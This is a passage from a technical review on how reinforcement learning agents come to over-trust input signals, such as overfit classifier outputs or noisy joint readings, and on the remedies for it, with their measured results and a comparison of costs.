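Methods for lists of numbers, such as joint positions, face the same difficulty. Grooten and colleagues trained a sparse network that keeps replacing its weakest connections, and the connections gradually moved from noise to useful inputs. On the Humanoid robot with 90% noise, a version based on the TD3 algorithm reached a return of 4,968 with 262,400 weights in its policy network, while standard TD3 reached 817 with about a million. A sparse network with fixed connections scored in between, so both having fewer connections and moving them helped.

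They also shuffled the order of all the inputs every million steps without telling the agent. Its performance dropped sharply after each shuffle, then recovered faster than a standard network's. An agent that keeps learning can therefore change which inputs it uses if its rewards reflect a change in the inputs. During ordinary training with an overfit bit, the rewards provide no such signal, and the bit's connections would be among the strongest.

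Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's 2026 method keeps only inputs that the agent's actions affect. It matched an agent given only the real inputs in 11 of 12 settings, while methods based on correlation often did worse than no filtering. In one test, a hidden process influenced both the agent's actions and 12 irrelevant inputs, and a correlation-based method accepted an average of 8.5 of those inputs. Randomising the actions avoided this error.

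This method would hide the two-door bit. In object-goal navigation, though, it would keep an object detector's output no matter how badly the detector had overfitted, because that output changes as the robot moves.

### Correcting the trust itself

Dropping, gating and filtering a signal cannot detect that it will get worse after training, and neither can penalizing unneeded tool calls. Two kinds of remedy directly address the agent's trust in the signal.

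The designer can make the signal's quality in training match its quality in use, for instance through cross-fitting. Changing the training images might also help. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) added generated videos with new backgrounds and lighting to robot demonstrations, and report in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that success in unfamiliar conditions rose by over 54%. The added videos break a link between background and action, but this method would break the link between an overfit classifier's output and the correct answer only if the classifier ran again on the altered images and no longer recognised them.

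Otherwise, the agent needs feedback after training. It can keep learning from rewards on new scenes, or use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the signal's reliability. If the designer also retrains the classifier on those scenes, the classifier's predictions there become in-sample and the problem returns.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Data needed | Cost if the signal is good | Extra computation | Corrects over-trust in an overfit signal |
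|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the signal | None | Sometimes a lower score | Very little | No |
| Learned masks | None | May hide useful evidence | A second network | No |
| Cross-fitting | None set aside | Slightly too little reliance | One more predictor per fold | Yes |
| Matched noise | Held-out scenes to measure accuracy | Wastes correct predictions in training | Very little | On average |
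| Further training | New scenes with rewards | None expected | More training | Yes |

The extra computation these methods need can be small or considerable. The method of Liu, Cheng and Bogdan takes random actions for about 32,000 steps before a 300,000-step training run. Cross-fitting repeats only the predictor's training, and the predictor is often much smaller than the agent. Training five versions of an agent as large as the one Tong and colleagues used would take a lot of computation, since each training run of one policy took them about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

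Testing whether an agent does better without its predictor may require less held-out data than it seems. Suppose a designer has trained the two-door agent with dropping and keeps 150 scenes that neither the agent nor the classifier has seen. If the designer runs the agent on each scene with and without the bit, the two runs would disagree on about 68 scenes. A standard statistical test would then have about an 80% chance of confirming that the agent does better without the bit. If the classifier were instead 80% accurate on new scenes, switching it off would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.75.
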